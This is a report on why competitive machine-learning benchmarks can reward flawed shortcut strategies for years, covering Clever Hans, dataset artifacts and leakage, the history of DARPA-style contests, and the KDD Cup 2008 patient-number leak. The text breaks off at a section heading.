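# Why competitive benchmarks let flawed solution strategies go unnoticed for years

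## What is a competitive benchmark, and what makes a winning strategy flawed?

A competitive benchmark ranks many teams' AI systems by their score on one task, using the same data for everyone. A system can score highest for the wrong reason. Suppose the task is to sort photographs of skin lesions into harmless and worrying ones, and someone has already circled the worrying lesions by hand in some of the photographs. A system that has learned to look for circles will sort those photographs correctly, but it will be useless on a patient nobody has examined yet. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), who all worked at Kaggle, a company that hosts these contests, list such circles among the flaws found in real contests, along with file sizes and picture shapes that revealed the answer, in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*.

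### The parts of a contest

The task in a contest can be defined in words or by examples. In words, speech recognition means turning a recording into a transcript. Defined by examples, it is whatever gets from each recording in a given set to the transcript paired with it. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) takes this distinction from David Schlangen, who calls the two definitions intensional and extensional. The distinction matters here because organizers (the people or bodies who build the data, set the rules and publish the ranking) announce the task in words but score it by the examples. If the two definitions differ, a system can score well without doing the task described in words.

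The organizers collect examples and attach the right answer, or "label", to each. Contestants, who may be individuals or teams, get some of the labeled examples as training data for building their systems. The organizers hold back the rest as a test set, used only to score the finished systems. In the classic arrangement, both sets are drawn at random from the same source. For a yes-or-no task, the score is often plain accuracy, the share of the n test examples for which f(x) = y, where f is the system, x is an example and y is its label. Sculley and colleagues explain that random division works because every correlation in the training data also appears in the test data, so the score is a fair estimate of how the system will do on further examples from that source. The correlation between circles and worrying lesions therefore appears in the test data too.

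A competitive benchmark gives every system the same test and ranks them by score. On Kaggle, contestants can upload predictions repeatedly during the contest, and a public leaderboard shows how they did on part of the hidden labels, typically about 30 per cent. The remaining labels decide the final order after the deadline. Other benchmarks are standing leaderboards with no deadline, and in language research the usual form is the shared task, a contest tied to a scientific workshop. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) calls identical testing a key tenet of benchmarking because, if the conditions are constant, any difference in results must come from the systems themselves. This supports the conclusion that system A beat system B on this data, but it doesn't show how either of them did it.

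The last part is a team's report describing its system. DrivenData's *Meet the winners of the Hakuna Ma-Data Challenge*, about a contest on wildlife photographs, is a typical example. The runner-up, who won $6,000, starts his summary with the image width he used (512 pixels), the method of resizing, the two neural networks he trained and the layers he froze while training them. Another engineer could follow these steps and get about the same score without learning which features of a photograph the system relies on.

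### Clever Hans

The best-known case of right answers for the wrong reason is that of a horse named Hans. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes how Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher, exhibited him free of charge in a Berlin courtyard. Von Osten had spent four years teaching Hans arithmetic, rewarding him with bread and carrots. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. Asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. He also seemed to read, tell the time and know the calendar, and several zoologists said they were convinced. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. They did not claim that the horse could think, but many newspaper readers thought they had.

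Oskar Pfungst, who worked at the psychologist Carl Stumpf's institute in Berlin, ran the decisive tests that October and November. The case is usually dated to 1907 because his book came out in German that year. Pfungst varied what the questioner knew. In one series he showed the horse cards with numbers on them, which the questioner had seen in some trials and nobody present had seen in others. When the questioner knew the number, Hans got 98 per cent of 42 trials right. When nobody knew it, he got 8 per cent of 49. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When they repeated each sum with both men knowing the total, he got 29 right. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or sulking horse.

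To find out which sense Hans was using to pick up cues from the questioner, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in only two of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, but in 89 per cent of the 56 in which he could. Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and found the signal. After posing a problem, a questioner leans forward slightly to watch the horse's hoof, and when the expected number arrives, his head gives a small upward jerk. Hans began tapping at the lean and stopped at the jerk. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements deliberately. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind went the same way. Pfungst is explicit that a questioner could stop Hans even with his back turned, because the signal was the movement of the head and not, as later retellings often say,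 the face.

Counting correct answers could not have revealed that Hans was watching heads, because the questioner in the courtyard nearly always knew the solution. There, a horse that calculates and a horse that watches heads will both score close to 100 per cent, however many questions they are asked. The two explanations predict different scores only when the cue is removed. A calculating horse should then do just as well, but Hans's score fell by 90 percentage points. Sending von Osten away, which many people thought was the decisive test, ruled out fraud by him but not the cue, because the strangers who took his place also unknowingly leaned forward and jerked their heads.

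An intervention test, like Pfungst's experiment, adds or removes a suspected cue to see whether the answers change. Such tests are easy to do badly. The blinders von Osten first supplied were too small, and Hans got 72 per cent right in the trials where nobody could tell whether he had peeped round the edge. Anyone who counted those trials as "blinded" would have concluded that Hans did not rely on sight. In the calendar tests, he got 4 of 14 dates right although the questioner did not know them, but the horse's keeper was standing by and knew those four.

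Von Osten seems to have been honest. When Hans failed the first blinder tests, von Osten was astonished, and furious with the horse. Stumpf concluded that Hans had learned over four years to watch people's heads, because their movements were a reliable guide to correct taps, which von Osten rewarded with carrots. Training a machine-learning system has the same weakness, because it rewards answers that match the labels, whatever those answers are based on. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Melanie Mitchell presents Pfungst's controls as a model that AI evaluation largely ignores. She writes that nearly all studies of benchmark performance report only accuracy, but this is an experienced researcher's impression and she gives no count.

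### Artifact, cue, shortcut, leakage

Four terms for what can go wrong overlap in ordinary use, and it helps to keep them apart.

A dataset artifact is a pattern that comes from how someone collected or prepared the data and is not part of the task. Sculley and colleagues describe one from a Kaggle contest on detecting alien signals in radio-telescope recordings. Because no real alien signals were available, the organizers added artificial ones to genuine recordings. They took care to match the averages and the spread, but their code stored the artificial signals as 16-bit numbers and the recordings as 32-bit numbers. The difference in rounding alone was enough to tell which recordings contained a signal.

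A cue is a feature of the input that predicts the right answer in the given data. *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, a 2019 essay in The Gradient by the language researcher Benjamin Heinzerling, describes an image classifier that supposedly told criminals from law-abiding people by their faces but in fact used smiles as its cue. Using a cue can also be legitimate, as when dermatologists look at the ragged edge of a mole. Heinzerling argues that a good learner should find patterns that belong to the task, so whether a pattern is a fault depends on what the people who set the task intended.

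A shortcut is a strategy that scores well by relying on a cue that would not hold in real use. Sculley and colleagues mention medical data in which the make of the machine was correlated with the disease. If a hospital sends its sickest patients to one scanner, a system can do well by recognizing that scanner, until the hospital replaces it. In the PASCAL VOC image contest, one system identified horses partly by a photographer's tag printed on the pictures.

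Leakage occurs when a system receives information about the answer that it would not legitimately have in real use. The alien-signal contest also had leakage. The organizers had processed the files class by class and forgot to reset the timestamps, so a file's date revealed its label. In the 2008 KDD Cup, a contest on breast cancer, the patients' identification numbers did much the same.

All four terms can apply to the same flaw. The circle on the skin photograph is an artifact of how someone prepared the picture, and it is a cue. A system that relies on it is taking a shortcut. The circle is also leakage, because whoever drew it had already formed an opinion about the lesion, which is what the system is supposed to do.

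### Shortcuts, open leaks, cheating and overfitting

Like von Osten, a team that trains its system in good faith may end up with a shortcut and never know. The team breaks no rule, its score is genuine, and its report is accurate about everything the team knew.

A leak that contestants find and use openly is a different case. Before a Kaggle contest on predicting laboratory earthquakes, a research paper had described the test data, with summary statistics and a graph, and a few teams found the paper and benefited from it. In another contest, on the running times of AI programs, the organizers had shuffled two subsets of the data with the same random seed, and teams noticed that the order of one improved their predictions for the other. Contestants often discuss such finds in public. Sculley and colleagues report that the median featured contest on Kaggle drew 1,400 forum messages in a year,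 and they conclude that leaks come to light quickly when thousands of teams are competing. Kaggle's own staff have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for leaks that somebody notices. They also remark that teams will exploit anything that helps "knowingly or unknowingly", and the difference between an open leak and a hidden shortcut is often whether the team knows what it is exploiting. For example, one contestant might have spotted the rounding error in the alien signals and written a line of code to use it, while another might have trained a neural network that used the error without the contestant's knowledge, and believed that the network could detect aliens.

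Deliberate cheating requires intent and concealment. In January 2020, Kaggle disqualified the winning team from a contest to predict how quickly shelter animals would be adopted. According to Vice's *Kaggle Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the team had fraudulently obtained test data and hidden the fact.

Contestants can overfit a test set by using it repeatedly, even if the data has no artifacts and they know nothing about the task. Imagine a contestant who uploads k lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above one half on the n labels behind the public leaderboard, and combines them by majority vote. The combined list will beat one half on the leaderboard by a margin that grows roughly as √(k/n), but it will still score one half on labels that played no part in the selection. Organizers therefore limit submissions. In 2015 the organizers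 of the ImageNet contest, then the leading annual event in image recognition, barred a team from the Chinese company Baidu for twelve months for submitting too often, as *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* recounts. The press called it cheating, and the team had broken a rule, but the rule existed to prevent overfitting. Overfitting may do less damage in ordinary contests. Sculley and colleagues were surprised by how closely public and final rankings on Kaggle agree.

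Overfitting and shortcuts are different flaws, though people who write about benchmarks often conflate them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarizes critics as saying that researchers "overfit to benchmarks, building models that exploit data artifacts". The obvious remedy is a fresh test set. If the new examples come from the same source, an overfitted score drops, but a score that rests on an artifact stays up because the new examples contain the artifact too.

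The rest of this report focuses on shortcuts that nobody knows about, with leaks, cheating and overfitting as comparisons. Unknown shortcuts are the hardest of these to catch, because contestants can't report a shortcut they don't know about and the leaderboard looks the same as it would if the system could do the task.

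## How did scored contests become the measure of AI research?

Despite this blind spot, researchers came to rely on leaderboards because leaderboards made it possible to check the claims that AI researchers made to their funders, which nobody could do before. The method goes back to at least 1959, when Bill Highleyman outlined many of its principles in a doctoral thesis on recognizing handwritten characters. He also mailed his dataset to other researchers so they could try their own methods on the same characters. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a philosophical study of what benchmark scores can prove, mentions him in a footnote.

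According to Hardt, benchmarks saw some use in the 1960s, fell out of use in the 1970s and became popular only in the late 1980s. Research on searching document collections was an exception, with shared tasks from the 1960s onward, according to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019). In most of AI, researchers judged one another's work by argument and demonstration until funding ran out.

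### Pierce's attack on speech recognition

In 1969 John R. Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He had supervised the team that developed the transistor, so his opinion carried weight with funders. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of a leading speech researcher, quotes the letter at length. Pierce compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea, and he accused the field of attracting money through glamour and deceit. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment," and wrote that the typical researcher builds an elaborate system that does very little or fails for obscure reasons, and that nobody gains any dependable knowledge from it.

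Pierce also made a technical argument that a machine could take general dictation only if it knew English about as well as a native speaker does. Furui (2015), in an essay also called *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarizes his example of a noisy train, where native speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot, because listeners are always guessing at what they have missed. The argument implied that engineers should leave the general problem alone until scientists understood language much better.

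Bell Labs dropped speech recognition for several years, until Itakura, a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT, took it up again. Most other American groups worked only on very small problems, such as recognizing isolated words from one known speaker, or stayed out of the field. Pierce had already chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation.

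The letter complains that sponsors could not check what researchers claimed, and that the work produced no knowledge of why a system succeeded or failed. A contest on fixed data is a very good way to check claims, but it does much less to explain the results, because a team can win without anyone finding out why its system works.

### DARPA's common task framework

Fred Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, treated speech recognition as a statistical problem. His group compared rival algorithms on stable training and test sets and scored them automatically. In Liberman's view, this turned speech research into an experiment in Pierce's sense and left very little room for glamour or deceit.

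DARPA, the US military's research agency, built a funding program on the same idea. Liberman credits Charles Wayne, who started a speech program there in 1986. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based partly on interviews, credits another program manager, Allen Sears, who in 1985 had a small budget and wanted a quick way to measure what it bought. In this account, Wayne saw promise in Sears's proposal and organized the first contest. DARPA would choose the task, teams would compete for the highest accuracy on recordings they had not seen, and the winner would get the grant. Every team had to share its methods. People called this the common task framework or, more dismissively, a bake-off.

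The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a rule-based system. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which uses probabilities estimated from recordings to find the words most likely to have produced a stretch of sound. BBN won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical model won easily. The two results settled a debate that had gone on for years. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that theory-minded linguists had previously dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

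DARPA valued scored contests mainly as protection from inflated claims. Kenneth Church, then a young researcher, writes in his survey with Hestness that during the boom years researchers promised more in each grant proposal than in the last, and declared the old problems solved at the end of each round. In 1988 Church was scared to present a paper on labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on, because people had told him that this problem and the rest of syntax were already solved. The audience was pleased to see something that actually worked. Church and Hestness believe that nobody in America could have got funding at that time for a program without Wayne's emphasis on evaluation.

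Researchers got a well-defined task and data that few groups could have afforded to collect alone. They also got steady funding, because gradually falling error rates could justify the next grant even when there was no product to show. Liberman reports that many complained at first that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But teams could also use a score on fixed data to see at once whether a change had helped, and groups that had objected to two tests a year were soon running their own every hour. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) recall in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that the Linguistic Data Consortium opened in 1992 to supply data, because limited access to it was holding back research.

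Researchers gradually stopped relying on explanation to show that their work was valuable. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in language papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later. By 2019 they worried that publication depended on numbers "and little else", and that researchers no longer thought it necessary to discuss how a system works. Koch and Peterson point out that in machine learning papers, tables of final accuracy have largely replaced learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so show how efficiently a method learns. DARPA's rule about sharing methods was supposed to produce the knowledge that Pierce had found missing, but describing a method, as the wildlife contestant did, does not usually explain why it scores well.

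### From speech to the rest of AI

The contests spread first to neighboring problems. The Message Understanding Conferences, on extracting facts from written reports, began in 1987. In the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which followed in 1992, systems searched the same documents for the same queries. Academic communities then set up contests on their own initiative rather than DARPA's. The KDD Cup, in data mining, began in 1997. SemEval, a series of shared tasks on the meaning of words and sentences, grew out of a contest in 1998. PASCAL VOC, on recognizing objects in photographs, ran from 2005 to 2012.

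Machine learning also had standing benchmarks that anyone could download. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, trace these to David Aha, who created a public repository of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, as a graduate student. For decades, applied machine learning centered on ranking algorithms by their test scores on such datasets. Companies such as Netflix began to sponsor their own contests, and in 2010 Kaggle began hosting contests as a business. The ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017. Koch and Peterson write that over the same years, beating the best previous score became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major machine-learning conferences.

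Other sciences also took up the practice. CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, began in 1994. Thirty years later, John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in a Nobel Prize for models that had far outperformed earlier methods at CASP. Freiesleben and Zezulka count this as the first Nobel for benchmark-driven research.

### How a contest changed SRI's system

SRI International, a research institute in California, watched the first Message Understanding Conference and competed in the later ones. Its system, TACITUS, was designed to really understand text. It worked out the full grammatical structure of each sentence, translated it into logic, and then searched for the assumptions that would best explain what the text said. *The Tacitus System* (Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues, 1991) describes the 1989 texts as short naval reports full of jargon, misspellings and missing punctuation.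 After the third conference, Hobbs and colleagues still argued that a principled analysis could cope with real texts if engineers added ways to handle unknown words and skip irrelevant sentences, although many people assumed that working with such texts meant giving up on complete interpretation.

A year later they had changed their minds. For the fourth conference, in 1992, SRI built a new system called FASTUS, which Appelt, Bear and colleagues, in *SRI International FASTUS System MUC-4 Test Results and Analysis*, call a "significant departure" from the old design. FASTUS used finite-state automata, simple devices that scan a text word by word for set patterns. A pattern such as "X was kidnapped by Y" is enough to fill in two blanks on a form about a terrorist incident, and the system can ignore the rest of the sentence.

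Two of the team's reasons came from the third conference. A group from the University of Massachusetts had done well there with a fairly simple system, and SRI's researchers concluded that the simpler system did less processing, but the right kind. They had also been embarrassed to report that TACITUS needed 36 hours to process 100 messages, whereas FASTUS needed 11 minutes for the same number.

In *SRI: Description of the JV-FASTUS System Used for MUC-5* (1993), Appelt, Hobbs and colleagues at SRI acknowledged that the name FASTUS was misleading. TUS stands for "Text Understanding System", but FASTUS only extracts information, which is a much simpler problem. Two years later, in *SRI International FASTUS system MUC-6 test results and analysis* (1995), the team wrote that the result at the fourth conference had helped to show that such methods were viable.

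FASTUS filled in forms by matching patterns, a legitimate method that would still work on new reports of the same type, unlike the shortcut that the photographer's tag allowed. But the organizers had called the task message understanding and scored the filled-in forms, so a team could do well without trying to understand the messages. Everyone knew this about FASTUS because its builders had chosen the design and described it, but the builders of a neural network that had learned similar patterns might not have known.

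### Koch and Peterson's monoculture

Some sponsors were uneasy about the contests early on. Wayne's *Session 14* summarizes a session at a 1992 DARPA workshop in which five government officials gave their views. John Prange of the National Security Agency worried that too many speech groups were using variations on hidden Markov models, and that the evaluations might be pushing work toward whatever was easy to evaluate. Tim Anderson, from an Air Force laboratory, thought it unwise for most of the field to pursue one approach, and suspected that the yearly tests kept people from leaving it. A visitor said that researchers were staying too close to familiar methods. A senior researcher replied that playing down evaluation would "torpedo progress", and a government employee in the audience added that anyone with an unconventional approach still had to show that it brought some benefit.

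Koch and Peterson take Prange's and Anderson's complaint much further, arguing that benchmarking helped turn AI into an "epistemic monoculture", a field that values only predictive accuracy and pursues it only by building ever larger neural networks. In most sciences, they write, researchers judge a claim slowly and by several standards, such as simplicity, explanatory power and cost. Benchmarking reduces these to a single number. Once a high-status publication requires a record score, the safest choice is to improve the current best system slightly.

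Their evidence comes from archives, 45 interviews and a count of publications. For the count, they searched some 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords associated with five approaches, and estimated how fast researchers were publishing on each. Publication on neural networks began rising sharply in 2013, the year after a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's. Publication on the other approaches stayed roughly level while the field grew very fast, so their share fell sharply. An anonymous principal scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the path of least resistance, because it guarantees at least some improvement in the score.

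The count is good evidence that the field narrowed, but weaker evidence that benchmarks were the reason. Koch and Peterson give several other causes, including graphics chips that were unusually well suited to neural networks and companies with the money and data to exploit them. By their account, contests coexisted with a healthy variety of methods for about 25 years. They attribute this to the influence that peer reviewers and theorists still had, and to scarce data and computing power, which kept the methods' performance roughly level. This seems plausible, but it implies that contests narrow a field only under certain conditions, chiefly when one method keeps improving as people spend more on it. Speech recognition in 1992 may have been an earlier, smaller case of this.

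Dataset use is concentrated too. A 2021 study by Koch and three colleagues found that datasets from about a dozen institutions accounted for at least half of all recorded use, as Koch discusses in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). If one of those datasets contains an artifact, a large part of the field trains its models on it.

A later version of the monoculture paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds an argument about why researchers come to depend more on benchmarks. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large neural networks excel. Because these networks are hard to interpret, they are harder to judge in any other way, so researchers rely on benchmarks even more. This leaves researchers least likely to notice shortcuts when their systems are best at finding them.

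Critics now routinely cite the thesis. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, uses it to explain why other methods faded after about 2014. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites it in proposing that the field value ideas, tested by experiments designed for them, above small leaderboard gains.

### The case for contests

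The best argument for contests is the progress of the fields that adopted them. Liberman wrote in 2010 that speech recognition and machine translation had become quite workable in many applications through many small improvements over several decades, without any major breakthrough. Pierce had expected the science to come before the engineering. The contests let engineers go ahead without the science, and they eventually built the dictation machines that he had thought would need a native speaker's knowledge of English.

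Contests also helped unfashionable methods gain acceptance. Church and Hestness recall that before contests, language researchers belonged to rival schools, and reviewers gave high marks to papers from their own. Bob Moore, a contributor to Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was sure that his approach could not be useful. He came to appreciate it after he began meeting Jelinek at DARPA's gatherings about five years later. Neural networks benefited in the same way. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson remembers the stigma attached to them and says that without striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood, the field might have taken many more years to accept them, or might never have accepted them.

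These cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that contests are inherently conservative, but the two sides may be describing different kinds of newcomer. An outsider whose method already scores much higher, as BBN's did in 1988 and AlexNet did in 2012, can persuade a field very quickly. A leaderboard is little help to someone whose idea would need ten years of poor scores before it succeeded, and a publication count cannot show how many such ideas people abandoned.

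The two sides also disagree about how much explanation matters. In a 2017 award speech at NeurIPS, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because its practitioners could not explain why their methods worked. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied angrily that refusing to use a method that works better, just because nobody has a theory of it yet, is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. The history of speech recognition supports LeCun. But his reply assumes that a better score means a method works better, which isn't true when the score comes from a shortcut.

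Over decades of progress, scores generally rose along with real ability, but this doesn't show that any particular winner was sound. Church and Hestness report that Jack Godfrey told them he had seen a large gap between systems' performance in academic bake-offs and their performance on the tasks that sponsors cared about, but they give no figures. Later studies have tested more carefully whether rankings hold up on new data.

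Hardt accepts the ethical and scientific case against benchmarks but still calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that statisticians would have locked the test sets away, while machine-learning researchers put them on the internet for everyone to use, and the method succeeded anyway. He considers the scientific reasons for this success much less clear than the success itself.

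### What a score can support

Freiesleben and Zezulka try to supply some of those reasons by treating a benchmark as a measuring instrument, much like an intelligence test. They write the logic as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the scores of a set of models F, A is a set of further assumptions, and I is the conclusion to be drawn. The narrowest conclusion is that a model will do about as well on more examples of the same kind. Three assumptions are enough to support it: the test data played no part in building the model, the examples are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them.

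In 1987, DARPA wanted to know which team's system made fewer mistakes on a task DARPA had chosen, and it needed little more than the scores to find out. Researchers now use scores to support much broader conclusions, such as that computers are getting better at recognizing objects in general. These conclusions require additional assumptions that somebody has to defend. To conclude from a high score that a system can recognize horses, one has to assume, among other things, that it isn't reading a photographer's tag. Benchmark builders often leave such assumptions undefended. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, in which slightly fewer than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what their builders said they did.

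## Why does a held-out test set fail to expose a flawed strategy?

A winning system can meet all three of Freiesleben and Zezulka's assumptions and still rely on a photographer's tag, because test accuracy estimates how often the system's answers are correct, regardless of how it reaches them.

### What test accuracy estimates

Imagine the contest's source as an enormous pile of labeled examples, P, from which the organizers take both the training set and the test set at random. A system f has a true accuracy on that pile:

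acc_P(f) = the probability that f(x) = y when (x, y) comes at random from P

Nobody can check the whole pile, but the share of test examples that f gets right estimates this probability. With n test examples and a true accuracy of a, the estimate is typically off by about √(a(1 − a)/n). For a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, this is about one percentage point with 1,000 examples and a tenth of a point with 100,000.

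The estimate applies only to P. A clinic that buys the system will photograph its own patients, and those photographs form a different pile, Q, which researchers call "out-of-distribution" data. The clinic needs acc_Q(f) to be high, but a high acc_P(f) doesn't guarantee that unless P and Q are alike in the respects f relies on.

### Two systems with one score

Some invented numbers for the skin-lesion contest show how far apart the two accuracies can be. Suppose that half the lesions in the contest's photographs are worrying, and that someone has circled 85 per cent of the worrying ones and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. One system, the lesion system, examines the lesion itself and is right 90 per cent of the time, with or without a circle. Its rival, the circle system, answers "worrying" if there is a circle and "harmless" if there isn't. If w is the share of worrying lesions, c₁ the share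 of worrying lesions with a circle and c₀ the share of harmless lesions with one, then

acc(circle system) = w·c₁ + (1 − w)·(1 − c₀)

On the contest's photographs this comes to 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.90, the same as the lesion system's accuracy. At a clinic where nobody has drawn on the photographs, c₁ and c₀ are both zero. The circle system then labels every lesion harmless and misses every patient who needs treatment. Its accuracy falls to 0.50, while the lesion system's stays at 0.90.

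A larger test set doesn't help, and it can even do harm. With 1,000 test photographs, each system would get about 900 right, and luck would decide which ranked higher. With 100,000, each would get about 90,000 right, so the extra photographs would only measure the same accuracy more precisely. Now suppose the circles were slightly more reliable and marked 89 per cent of the worrying lesions, giving the circle system a true accuracy of 0.92 on the contest's data. With 1,000 test photographs, the lesion system would still finish ahead by luck roughly one time in twenty, provided the two systems' mistakes were unrelated. With 10,000, it would practically never finish ahead, so the larger test would make the wrong system more certain to win.

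Real systems are more likely to mix the two strategies. With the original circles, a system that answered "worrying" whenever it found a circle, and otherwise examined the lesion as well as the lesion system does, would score 92 per cent in the contest and 90 per cent at the clinic. It would rank above the lesion system without being any better for patients, and nobody could tell from its total score how much the circles had contributed. A real mixed system would probably be worse at examining lesions, because training does less to improve that skill when circles can supply most of the right answers.

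*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022), a paper on preventing shortcuts, formally defines a shortcut by comparing a system's error on Q with the intended solution's error on Q. Organizers who have only P therefore cannot apply the definition.

### Why a learner may settle on the cue

Often more than two rules fit the contest's data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The moons are smaller, and a shape's position is correlated with its type. A system could therefore go by shape, number of white pixels or position, and any of these rules would pass a test on pictures from the same source. People go by shape, but a standard neural network trained on these pictures learned to go by position. A new test can only catch reliance on a cue that it changes, so pictures with randomized sizes would expose a system that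 counted pixels but would not expose the network if the positions stayed the same.

Simplicity is one reason a learner might prefer the cue. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) considers a learner that chooses the shortest rule fitting its training data. Suppose the intended rule accepts a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones, and the training set contains only two such strings. A list of the two strings can be shorter than a description of the pattern, so the learner may choose the list, which fits the training data perfectly but fails on longer strings. In another of the paper's examples, the learner is given points joined by lines and must decide whether two of them lie exactly opposite each other on a loop. In the training examples, this question always has the same answer as the simpler question of whether the two points are connected.

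The problem also occurs in practical systems. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examined image recognition, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and clinical risk prediction from health records. In each area, one training procedure could produce many systems that did equally well on held-out data but could behave very differently in use. The paper calls such a procedure underspecified. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring underspecification by counting the ways to fit the training data that lead to different predictions on other data. The more such ways there are, the more the result depends on arbitrary factors such as chance events during training.

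Testing on data from another source can work very well if the cue is missing there, but the cue may also appear in the new data. In the skin example, images from a second clinic would not expose the flaw if its doctors also circled worrying lesions. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts* (2025) ranked popular question-answering systems by their scores on other datasets and by how much they relied on known shortcuts. The datasets differed vastly in how well they revealed the shortcuts, and many shortcuts worked on several datasets.

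### The patient numbers in KDD Cup 2008

The 2008 KDD Cup, a real contest on detecting breast cancer from X-rays, had a cue almost as plain as the circles. Siemens Medical Solutions supplied the data, with the training set available from April and the test set from June, according to KDnuggets' announcement, *KDD Cup 2008* (2008). The training set covered 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. Instead of the X-rays, contestants received data on 102,294 suspicious spots that Siemens's software had picked out, 623 of them cancerous. The data gave each spot's coordinates and 117 measurements, whose meaning the organizers did not explain. Each patient also had an identification number, which should have been medically meaningless.

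The winning team, from IBM and Tel Aviv University, looked at the numbers anyway. *Breast Cancer Identification* (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008) reports that the numbers fell into three widely separated ranges, and that the highest range divided again into a small group with a great deal of cancer and a large group with none. The table's counts of patients with cancer are approximate because they are calculated from the team's rounded percentages.

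| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer | Patients with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% | about 91 |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% | about 4 |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% | 18 |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% | 0 |

A rule that flags every patient whose number is below 20,000 or between 4,000,000 and 4,870,000 would pick out 275 people, or 16 per cent of the total. They would include about 109 of the 118 patients with cancer, or 92 per cent. This share is approximate because the counts in the table add up to about 113 rather than 118. The rule uses no medical information, yet two in five of the patients it flags would have cancer, compared with one in fourteen overall.

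The pattern held in the test data too. The winners suspected the organizers had combined patients from different institutions, perhaps a screening center with little cancer and a treatment center with a lot. The organizers later explained they had combined data from different time periods to get more cancer cases. Either way, the test patients came from the same mixture as the training patients, so a system that used the number would pass the test.

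The winners used the patient's number range and said so in their report. In the main task, systems ranked the suspicious spots and were scored on how many of the patients with cancer they found while raising between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms per image. A perfect score was 0.1, so 0.09 means that a system found 90 per cent of these patients on average over that range of false alarms. On the team's own split of the training data, adding the number range raised a simple classifier's score from 0.0834 to 0.0882. Averaging several versions of the classifier and reordering its output then raised the score to 0.0930, so the number range contributed as much as those two refinements together. The final entry scored 0.0933 on the official test, and the runner-up scored 0.089.

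The number mattered far more in the other task, which was to list as many patients as possible who were certainly healthy. A single patient with cancer disqualified the list. When the team ranked the training patients without the number, the first patient with cancer appeared within about the first 200; with it, the first typically appeared at around 1,100. The team submitted a list of 1,020 test patients. The first 970 were all the patients whose numbers fell in the range where the training data showed no cancer. The task was meant to save radiologists work by ruling out healthy patients, but a hospital using this method would have ruled patients out largely because of where their records came from.

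Deleting the column of patient numbers would not have solved the problem. The team reasoned that if the patients came from different sources, the images might differ too, for example in average brightness. They trained a model to guess a patient's number range from the 117 measurements, using only spots without cancer so that the disease could not reveal the range. The model's AUC was 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for the highest. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Perlich and colleagues concluded that all the participants had probably benefited from the leak to some extent without knowing it, and that all the reported scores were likely inflated.

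This experiment shows that the information was available to entries, but not how much any of them used it. Claudia Perlich later said in an interview, Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*, that the model "had no clue what to do with the images" and had merely worked out the location, but the 2008 results don't establish that.

### The missing diagnoses in INFORMS 2008

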